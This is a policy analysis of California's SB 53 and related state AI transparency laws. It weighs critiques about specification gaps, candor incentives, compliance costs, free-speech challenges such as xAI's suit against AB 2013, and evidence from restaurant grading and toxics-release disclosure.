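Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, found related problems in laws about the data that companies use to train AI. One of the paper's ten authors is Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California working group's report. The paper describes three fallacies, or gaps:

- a specification gap between a law's goal and the information it makes companies disclose;
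- an enforcement gap between the duty on paper and what anyone checks;
- an impact gap between publishing information and changing what companies or the public do.

Because of the specification gap, a company can comply fully and still tell readers almost nothing they need. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to say whether their training data includes personal information. Someone who wants to know whether it includes her own information would need to search the data, and no current law gives her that access. Similarly, under SB 53, legislators who want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon get a summary of whatever assessment the company chose to run. CDT warned that a summary merely rating the overall risk as "low" or "medium" is of limited use to researchers, regulators or the public.

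Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made the most extreme version of this argument in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025). It argued that nothing in the law stops a large AI company from declaring, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Publishing such a statement would be embarrassing, so a company is more likely to publish a framework that sounds responsible but commits it to little.

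Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (January 2026) reached a similar verdict by scoring SB 53 against ten principles. It rated the law "partial" on three, "vague" on five and "absent" on two, and concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions." The scores partly reflect the choice of principles, since one of the "absent" ratings was for data stewardship, which SB 53 doesn't try to regulate. The conclusion also goes a little too far, because large developers must summarize both their plans and the results of their assessments, although they choose the assessments.

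Zhu found some evidence that commitments weaken over time. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research and development compared with 2020–2024 rates. In a revision whose announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened," the company kept "substantially accelerating" but dropped the "2x" and changed the baseline to "historical rates."

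But SB 53 probably didn't cause most of this. Among revisions that came with an explanation, weakening was about as common before the law took effect as after. Companies also added 173 new commitments across all revisions. The data fit the idea that companies prefer flexible promises, but don't show that fear of a $1 million penalty is the reason.

### The candor problem

The complaint that reports favor their authors doesn't depend on anyone lying. It starts with the decision about how hard to look for danger.

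*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a company's decision whether to pay to find out how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary in the model, the company can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Buyers can't tell whether a silent company is hiding something or never tested. If disclosure is mandatory, the company must publish whatever it finds, so testing is worth less to it and fewer companies test. Buyers assume that an untested product carries average risk, and a company may prefer that to proof that its product is worse.

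Polinsky and Shavell found that disclosure mandates may still help consumers overall, because the benefit of seeing whatever information companies already have may outweigh the loss from reduced testing. They noted that this loss would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing itself. SB 53 regulates testing only indirectly, by holding large developers to the testing they promise in their frameworks.

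This example shows the problem with requiring companies to publish test results while letting them choose how thoroughly to test. Developers A and B have equally dangerous models. A thorough test costs 2 and finds the danger, while a light test costs nothing and misses it. Both publish their results truthfully, but readers can't tell how thoroughly either tested. They compete for business worth 10, which they split evenly if their reports look alike. If only one reports a danger, the other gets 8. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives A's payoff first.

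| | B tests thoroughly | B tests lightly |
|---|---|---|
| A tests thoroughly | 3, 3 | 0, 8 |
| A tests lightly | 8, 0 | 5, 5 |

A earns more by testing lightly whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore publish clean reports on dangerous models. They also earn more this way than if both tested thoroughly, so they have no financial reason to agree on harder tests. This can happen even if A doesn't suspect that its model is dangerous, because a thorough test of a safe model would produce the same clean report at an extra cost of 2.

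The example leaves out the harm a missed danger might do to the company itself, through lawsuits, lost customers or injuries to its own staff. If A expects that loss to exceed 5, it does better by testing thoroughly and fixing the problem. But a company wouldn't necessarily bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, since the victims of an engineered disease might have no connection to the company. The result also depends on what readers can see. If they could tell how hard each company had looked and gave the thorough tester 8 instead of 2, thorough testing would be the better choice whatever the other company did.

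The Clery Act creates the same incentive outside AI. Colleges that police their campuses well and encourage students to report crimes have more crimes to publish, so "virtuous colleges look dangerous," as Ben-Shahar and Schneider put it.

A frank warning may also help a competitor. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models how a rival decides whether to pursue an advance after another company publishes a finding about it. Under some conditions, the rival is certain to pursue the advance if the finding came from a mandatory audit, but may not if the company disclosed the same finding voluntarily. A company that foresees this has another reason not to look for such findings.

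However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published worrying assessments of their own models before any California law required it, so the market doesn't always punish candor severely. An alarming result can even serve as advertising for a model's capabilities. CDT also expected disclosure to encourage testing, because a developer would hesitate to skip an important test if it had to admit it publicly. That is plausible when readers know which tests to expect, but under SB 53 they know to expect only the tests that the company promises in its framework, and it can choose to promise only a few.

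The earlier calculation of when to start with disclosure treated *m*, the share of dangers that disclosure misses, as fixed. If the candor problem is serious, a mandate could raise *m* by making companies less willing to look for dangers.

### Transparency washing

CDT used the term "transparency-washing" for token disclosures that place no real burden on developers and create no real accountability. The related term "safetywashing" describes organizations that make themselves look safe by disclosing information or meeting formal metrics that do little to improve safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses safetywashing and recommends aiming disclosure duties at substantive safety outcomes. CDT supported the working group's approach overall but worried that poorly designed transparency rules would use up political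 will and regulatory capacity that better proposals needed.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue more broadly that disclosure takes the place of substantive rules. It appeals to lawmakers because it costs the government little and lets them show that they have acted. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which made lenders disclose their terms, passed the Senate by 92 votes to 0. Companies rarely resist hard because they would "rather disclose than be regulated" (Ben-Shahar 2014, *More Than You Wanted to Know*). Lawmakers can then consider the problem solved. Disclosure can even weaken existing protections. A court may refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term partly because the seller hid it, but a seller who used the required disclosure form can answer that the term wasn't hidden.

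SB 53's history only partly fits this account. A California State Assembly committee described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach," much narrower than SB 1047. But Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, so SB 53 didn't displace a stricter law that was about to take effect. It didn't end the debate either, because California has since recommended baseline standards.

The charge has more force at the federal level, where ARI directed it. California can amend its law fairly easily, while Congress can take years to change one even when most people agree that it should. ARI considered SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national framework, and quoted Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough." ARI also objected that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk that it finds in a model already in use, though the company's own framework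 might.

Ben-Shahar would not expect standards to help. He wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." But most of his evidence concerns ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions, such as home buyers who receive at least 50 forms when they close on a mortgage. The most important readers of SB 53 reports are officials, researchers and journalists who can study them as part of their jobs. He and Schneider accept that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it. Their account of how people fail to read disclosures therefore applies less well to frontier AI than their account of how companies write them.

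### Would standards be premature?

Defenders of SB 53's approach can reply that a standard written now would probably be bad. The science of testing frontier models is young, and the models change quickly. A company required to pass one official test might concentrate on that test and neglect dangers it doesn't cover.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider lend some support to this reply. They write that a specific mandate requires "extraordinary prescience and precision," which lawmakers are most likely to have when the information is already well known. Cigarette warnings became easier to write after everyone knew that smoking was dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* praises building codes for their clear standards, but attributes their balance between safety and economic output to "significant trial and error."

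This is a good reason not to write a single test or a maximum level of risk into a statute, but a much weaker reason to let companies decide how much to reveal about the tests they ran. CDT asked for enough scientific detail that independent experts could "analyze, critique, and replicate" an assessment, since even a good-faith assessment may contain serious errors. A company can provide that detail whatever test it uses, except where publishing it would be dangerous. The reproducibility requirement that legislators cut from the July 2025 bill would have been a step in this direction.

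Some supporters of flexibility are also open to a common format. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests studying templates that would standardize reports "without mandating overly stipulative guidelines."

Trial and error also works better when people can compare the results. If every company tests and reports differently, regulators will be slow to learn which tests predict real danger. A standard that is premature today could still be premature in five years, partly because nobody required the information needed to write it.

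### What the ban on false statements can reach

Defenders can also point to SB 53's ban on misleading statements and its requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that developers have "only weak incentives to mislead," because their reports leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim proves wrong. It concedes that outsiders may struggle to confirm a report's accuracy without access to a company's internal models.

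The reply works best against lying and concealment. If a large developer ran two assessments under its framework and published only the reassuring one, it would violate its duty to summarize both and might also be misleading the public. But both companies in the payoff table told the truth. Neither the ban nor the written record can expose a danger that a company never looked for, at least until something goes wrong.

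Vague statements are also hard to prove false, and the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Without an agreed standard for a good test, the Attorney General could struggle to show that a company was unreasonable to rely on a poor test.

The duty to follow a framework constrains a company, but only while a commitment remains in the framework. ARI pointed out that a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy, and it doesn't need any agency to accept its justification.

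Someone also has to discover the violation. Food labels are a discouraging precedent, even though they have a standard format and anyone with a laboratory can test the contents. Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random in 1994, 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later abandoned random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

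SB 53 has stronger penalties than California's training-data law, which names no enforcement agency. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement of that law to rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and lets injured private parties seek an injunction or restitution. But larger penalties don't help the state find violations, and ARI expected enforcement of SB 53 to depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

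## The case that mandated disclosure asks too much

Business groups argued that SB 53 asked too much. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told legislators that they would oppose the bill unless it changed. In their joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, they objected to the bill's reporting burden, deadlines, penalties and security risks. Other groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it outright.

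Some people who are wary of regulation support mandated disclosure. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favors free markets, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. He also credits transparency laws with holding developers to their safety commitments.

### What compliance costs

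Opponents said much more about the existence of compliance costs than about their size. The associations' letter, as the committee reproduced it, contains no dollar estimate. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns of "heavy compliance burdens" but doesn't estimate them in its discussion of the law. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce describes an economic analysis by the Chamber of comprehensive AI regulation nationwide. Such regulation would cover far more companies and duties than SB 53 does, so the analysis doesn't measure the cost of SB 53.

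The California working group replied that developers already produce much of the information for their own use. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic told legislators that the duties would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* makes the same argument for New York's frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act. New York imposed cybersecurity rules on financial companies in 2017, and the industry did not leave.

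Suppose, to use invented numbers, that complying with SB 53 occupies 15 people all year at $400,000 each, or $6 million. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $600 million and 0.03 percent for one that takes in $20 billion. If 12 of the 15 would have done the same work anyway, the law adds only $1.2 million.

But a report that can lead to a $1 million penalty costs more to write than a voluntary one, because lawyers have to check it. A transparency report must appear by the day a model is deployed, so a slow review could delay the launch. The reply is also weaker for a developer with a thin safety program, which would have to build a better program or publish a thin framework. SB 53 largely lets it publish the thin framework, so the lack of standards that other critics complain about is one reason the law costs little to obey.

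The associations argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. The law mostly addresses this by requiring only a short description in the first report and letting the developer amend it later. The associations also called a $1 million fine for a possible "paperwork error" excessive, though that is the maximum, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. Such a grace period would do little harm if a company had left a contact address off its website, but it would in effect extend the 15-day deadline for incident reports to about 75 days.

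The associations said California's general whistleblower law was enough and had a clearer test, because it protects reports of illegal conduct. The working group answered that some dangerous conduct is legal. SB 53 made some of that conduct illegal by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the general law should protect an employee who reports that a developer broke its framework. The special whistleblower protection matters most for dangers that the framework doesn't mention.

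The associations and the working group both objected to thresholds based on a company's size, since a small company can build a dangerous model. The group warned that such thresholds "may inadvertently ignore key players," but legislators still used a revenue threshold for the heavier duties. The objection to size thresholds conflicts with the complaint about cost, because removing the threshold would impose the full set of duties on the companies least able to pay for them.

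### Fifty states, or three

Another objection is to the number of state laws. Crenshaw counts more than 1,100 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025 and argues that a company operating nationwide must in effect follow the most restrictive state. The economist Patrick McLaughlin calls this the "50-state tollbooth problem" in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), after the tolls that slowed shipping on the medieval Rhine. Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating."

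The count of 1,100 exaggerates the problem for frontier developers, because it includes bills that never passed and bills about other kinds of AI. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted frontier safety laws. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepted that harmonizing state laws was "critical to reducing compliance burdens," and so far the three states have mostly harmonized theirs. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds "nearly identical definitions, requirements, and enforcement mechanisms" in the three laws.

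Some differences between the state laws remain. California gives a developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York gives it 72 hours. Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. Even specialists can get the details wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says Illinois went beyond California by requiring an anonymous internal reporting process with monthly updates, but California's SB 53 requires that too.

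A company can comply with all three laws by meeting the strictest version of each duty. This answers the complaint about confusion, but it confirms Crenshaw's point about the most restrictive state. Illinois will require audits of any large developer its law covers, wherever the developer is based, even though California's legislators dropped the same idea. Whether that is a problem depends on the value of the audits. CCIA argued against adding them to New York's bill, saying they would create "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety."

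*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a constitutional version of the objection. It argues that some state proposals would impose significant costs on out-of-state developers, often with unclear benefits for the state itself. The Constitution limits how far a state can burden interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs confined too tightly, even if they were raised in other states.

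The patchwork objection is mostly about who should regulate, so it isn't really an argument that disclosure asks too much. Londono thinks a federal AI framework could help consumers and industry if it replaced state laws. Anthropic also told California that it would prefer federal rules. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* quotes Daniel Didech, the lead House sponsor of the Illinois bill, as saying, "The states shouldn't be doing this."

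But Congress has not passed such a law. LawAI, a legal research institute, replied to academic critics that defeating state frontier laws would probably lead to worse law or none. SB 53 lets OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if it is at least as strict, so a developer wouldn't necessarily have to comply with both.

### Secrets and attackers

The associations' most serious warning in their letter was that without "ironclad safeguards," the bill "could unintentionally make us less safe." They were especially worried about the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, which collect sensitive information from every large developer in one state office that criminals or foreign governments might attack.

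Those who raised this objection cited the California report's advice to take care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities. But the same passage says companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security. The summaries are also confidential and need not describe a vulnerability precisely enough for anyone to exploit it, so the passage isn't an argument against them. The remaining concern is the practical one of whether OES can keep the summaries safe, which neither the report nor a confidentiality clause can settle.

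The report's distinction between general and specific details is also harder to apply than it sounds. If a model's safeguards block 98 percent of dangerous biology questions in English but only 70 percent in another language, a researcher needs the second number to judge the safeguards, but an attacker can use it to decide which language to write in. The group suggests that before a flaw is published, those who can fix it should be warned. This works if the developer can fix the problem in a few weeks, but less well if the weakness comes from the way the model was trained and nobody knows how to remove it.

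The associations wanted SB 53 to exempt trade secrets outright, instead of letting companies redact them only if they explain why. An exemption would save some legal work, but readers might never learn that a company had left anything out.

A court has already considered a trade-secret claim of this kind against a different law. On December 29, 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains that xAI relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, arguing under the Fifth that the state was forcing it to give up trade secrets. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that training data could hypothetically be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown that its own datasets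 or methods were uniquely sensitive. A developer would have a harder time making the same argument against SB 53, because that law lets developers redact trade secrets.

### When a state can make a company speak

The free-speech objection would remain even if disclosure cost nothing and leaked nothing. The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Courts decide how much protection a company gets roughly as follows:

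1. If the required speech is not commercial, the law usually faces strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
2. If the speech is commercial but involves opinion or controversy, the law faces intermediate scrutiny. It must directly advance a substantial interest without restricting or compelling much more speech than necessary.
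3. If the speech is commercial and "purely factual and uncontroversial," the law need only be reasonably related to a legitimate interest, without being unjustified or unduly burdensome. The state usually wins.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose the possible costs, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding a plain fact about his own services.

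In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court limited that test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply because the notice was about the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is controversial. It said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or uncontroversial factual disclosures about commercial products.

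*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a bigger problem for laws like SB 53. The case concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. California defended the law as a transparency measure. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, held that the reports were probably not commercial speech, because they made companies reveal their opinions on contested subjects. It also held that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. California later agreed not to enforce those provisions.

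Two other Ninth Circuit rulings suggest how judges might treat statements about risk. In 2023 the court refused to let California require a cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer and the warning was therefore not purely factual and uncontroversial. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content and report it to the state, even though the reports would be confidential. Confidentiality therefore wouldn't automatically protect SB 53's requirement for internal-use summaries. But the judges said that requiring businesses to measure and disclose other kinds of risk from their services might be acceptable. SB 53's defenders would certainly cite that remark, though it didn't decide the case.

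### xAI's appeal

xAI's case will test how these precedents apply to AI. Judge Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the lawsuit continues. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the law probably compels only commercial speech, because it gives the public information for deciding whether to use xAI's model or a competitor's. He was not entirely confident, however. According to LawAI, he cautioned that xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits."

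xAI appealed. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) describes a brief on California's side that compares the required summaries to ingredient labels and asks the Ninth Circuit to apply *Zauderer*. The Knight Institute (2026), which exists to defend free speech, also filed a brief supporting the state. On November 18, 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ruling, and the court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

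A win for California on AB 2013 wouldn't necessarily protect SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose where their training data came from and what kinds of data they used, while SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they decide whether a model is dangerous and what they concluded. SB 53's link to commerce is also weaker. Someone choosing between chatbots may want to know about their training data, but the people at risk from an AI-designed pathogen are mostly not customers of the company that trained the model.

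The working group's main argument, that disclosure gives legislators evidence, doesn't help much here. That evidence may serve a compelling interest, such as preventing mass deaths, but Bernal called AB 2013's disclosures commercial because they were useful to buyers. The group also argued that transparency helps consumers make informed decisions, and California would probably rely on that argument in court.

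### The most useful statements are the easiest to challenge

No court has ruled on SB 53, so the last column of this table is an inference from the cases above.

| What a large developer discloses | Kind of statement | Value as evidence of catastrophic risk | Likely legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, intended uses | Fact about the product | Very low | Low |
| Score on a named test | Fact, once someone has chosen the test | Moderate, or high if the test is good | Fairly low |
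| How the company defines a dangerous capability | Company policy | High | Moderate; resembles the definitions in *X Corp.* |
| Whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe | Judgment | Highest, if honest and well founded | Highest |

Bernal thought the state could probably require high-level facts under AB 2013, but Shen and colleagues found those same facts too thin to achieve the law's goals.

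A similar divide has emerged in California, where business groups challenged two climate reporting laws on free-speech grounds. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Companies can measure their own emissions fairly directly, but a report on future financial risk depends much more on judgment.

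SB 53 has some advantages over the laws that failed. It requires a company to report on the safety of its own product, which is less politically divisive than the definition of hate speech. It also lets the company reach its own conclusion. The glyphosate warning would have made sellers repeat a claim they disputed, but a developer that thinks its model is safe can say so under SB 53.

This affects what kind of disclosure standard California could safely add. If the state required every developer to label its model "high risk" under an official definition, the rule would look a lot like the glyphosate warning. If it required developers to run a specified test and publish the score, the hours spent and the tester's name, most of the report would consist of facts. The second standard would reduce the legal risk and make reports easier to compare, which would answer part of the complaint that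 SB 53 requires too little. But it would cost more than the current law, and a good score on the official test still wouldn't establish that the model was safe overall.

Nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53 itself. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), updated in August, describes a challenge to state AI laws under Executive Order 14365 as a possibility. Large developers have had little reason to sue. Anthropic supported the bill, OpenAI later called for a stronger law, and any company that sued would draw attention to whatever it didn't want to publish. A Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI could make suing more attractive, especially to a developer that already objects to publishing its risk assessments.

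## Does disclosure create reputational pressure that changes conduct?

SB 53's supporters also expect it to improve developers' conduct through reputational pressure, even if legislators learn nothing from the disclosures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* predicts that publication will push developers into a "race to the top" on safety, because outsiders will see who falls short. Economists have studied the underlying idea for more than forty years, and several older disclosure laws have been in force long enough for researchers to check whether they improved behavior.

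### Why the best developer would speak first

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller that can prove its quality at no cost will always do so. Dranove and Jin (2010) call this the "unraveling result" in their review of the research, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

Suppose five developers sell models with safety levels from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest. Each developer knows its own level and can prove it for free. Buyers pay more for a safer model, and they assume that any silent developer has the average level of all the silent ones.

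| Developers still silent | Level buyers assume for each | Who gains most by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Suppose five developers have safety levels from 1 to 5, and buyers who can't tell them apart treat each as a 3. Developer 5 publishes proof of its safety to get a higher price. That lowers the average of the other four to 2.5, which gives developer 4 a stronger reason to publish, and the process repeats until only developer 1 stays silent. Buyers can then infer its level from its silence. This pressure can also improve conduct, since developer 2 will raise its safety to level 3 if doing so costs less than the extra money buyers would pay.

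This result is awkward for defenders of SB 53. If it held for frontier AI, developers would already publish everything that matters, and the law would be unnecessary. If it doesn't hold, a mandate helps only where it corrects whatever keeps developers from publishing voluntarily.

The result depends on buyers being able to verify the claims. If anyone can claim to be a 5 without proof, all five developers will do so, and buyers will learn nothing from the claim and go back to treating everyone as a 3. Developer 5 then earns no more than developer 1, so it has no commercial reason to keep spending on safety. SB 53's ban on false statements deters outright lies, but a developer that chooses its own tests can look like a 5 without saying anything false.

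Dranove and Jin list eight further assumptions behind the result. One is that disclosure costs nothing. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 0.8 safety levels, developers 5, 4 and 3 still gain by disclosing. Developer 2 would gain only 0.5, so it stays silent along with developer 1. Another assumption is that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a game where informed players chose whether to reveal what they knew to others. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. If buyers in the example kept assuming that every silent developer was a 3, developers 1 and 2 could profit from silence indefinitely.

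From October 2011, inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, asked restaurant managers to decide before each inspection whether the county should post the resulting letter grade online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58 percent of inspections led to a posted grade. Since the county published the detailed violations anyway, the researchers could work out the missing grades, and 49 percent of the restaurants that declined would have earned an A. The cleanest A restaurants were less likely to post than weaker A restaurants, perhaps because a restaurant with an excellent reputation doesn't need to.

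A mandate can fix this problem, because when everyone has to post a grade, customers don't need to guess what a missing grade means. But it can't make customers care about the grade, and it doesn't by itself make the grade accurate.

### From publication to conduct

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who ran a research project on transparency laws at Harvard, traced the steps between a published fact and a safer product. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe an "action cycle" that runs roughly like this:

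1. A company publishes information it would otherwise have kept to itself.
2. Users notice the information, understand it and act on it.
3. The company notices what users did and why.
4. The company changes its practices in the direction the law intended.

In their terms, a law can have effects without being effective if people respond in ways that don't serve its purpose. They think the cycle usually works only when the information becomes part of the routines users and companies already follow when making decisions.

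The cycle could break when, for example, a bank chooses an AI model for its customer service. The bank's purchasing department may compare price, accuracy and data protection but never open the transparency report's section on biological weapons, in which case the cycle stops after step 1. Or the bank may reject a model partly because its safety report looked thin, but tell the vendor only that a competitor made a better offer, so the vendor cuts its price without changing its safety program.

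In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen transparency policies in the US and abroad and judged them "frequently ineffective or counterproductive." Their model of a law that worked was the Los Angeles requirement that restaurants post their grades in the window.

### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display the letter grade from their latest health inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Each city in the county could decide whether to adopt it. The county had already been inspecting restaurants for years, but now customers could see the results.

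Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records from 1996 to 1998 with tax data on restaurants' revenue and with hospital admissions across California. They found that posted hygiene grades raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its hygiene score. Afterward, a restaurant with an A took in 5 percent more than it would have with a B. Hospitalizations for foodborne illness also fell by 20 percent. Jin and Leslie used this to argue that kitchens had become cleaner, and that scores had not risen simply because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business.

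Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61 percent of the debates it identified over adopting grades. Daniel Ho, who later became a senior adviser to the working group behind the California AI report, had also accepted the result. He and his colleagues were planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades around Seattle when they noticed that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied too much to reliably reveal even a 20 percent effect. They returned to the Los Angeles study to find out why it had been different.

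A few years before Los Angeles introduced restaurant hygiene grades, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. Contamination at a single large egg ranch appeared to be the main cause. Illness fell across the region as the outbreak faded. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the whole of the rest of the state, most of which never had the outbreak, so they mistook the recovery for an effect of the grades.

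The rate of reported salmonella fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles in 1998, but it fell by 41 percent in neighboring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants. Ho and colleagues also ran Jin and Leslie's calculation on the other Southern California counties, as if they had introduced grades in 1998, and found nearly the same apparent effect. When they corrected the model so that foodborne and other digestive illnesses could follow separate trends outside Los Angeles as well as inside it, the effect of the grades disappeared.

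Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that hospitalizations had still fallen sharply in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They conceded that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties. That is possible, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because salmonella rates in both Los Angeles and Orange County had already dropped by about a fifth from their peaks before any restaurant posted a grade.

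Ho and colleagues did not retest the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still decent evidence that customers paid attention and that restaurants got better grades. It is much less clear that kitchens got cleaner, because the illness figures were the main evidence against the suspicion that inspectors had become more lenient. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, but either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors could explain that rise. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Ho of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious problems in how grading worked, including large differences between inspectors in New York.

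A later project in San Francisco gives somewhat firmer support. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes how researchers worked with the city to put hygiene scores on the review site Yelp, where people were already choosing restaurants. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by another 9 percent, and restaurants that got an alert were less likely to get a second one. The city had already published the scores elsewhere, so their placement seems to have mattered a good deal.

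### Factories, water utilities and surgeons

The Toxics Release Inventory resembles SB 53 more closely, because companies produce the figures themselves. Congress created it in 1986, and it requires US factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, releases of the chemicals it had tracked from the start fell by about 45 percent between 1988 and the late 1990s.

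When the first Toxics Release Inventory figures came out in June 1989, the economist James Hamilton found that the publicly traded companies in them lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later reported that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This link is some of the best evidence that publicity can change what a company does.

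The inventory's overall effect is harder to measure. Every large factory in the covered industries had to start reporting at about the same time, so researchers had no obvious comparison group, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which could also have reduced releases. Fung and colleagues accept that manufacturers reduced their releases, but note that some may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were more toxic, while others changed only their definitions or methods of estimating. The headline totals also add up pounds regardless of toxicity, so a factory that replaces 100 tons of a mild irritant with 10 tons of a potent carcinogen appears to have improved by 90 percent.

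*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about environmental reporting in general. Based on case studies and quantitative research, it finds that reporting rules often fail to change behavior and show the most promise when they work through a legal mechanism. It also finds that persuasion and market pressure had much less effect than people commonly believe.

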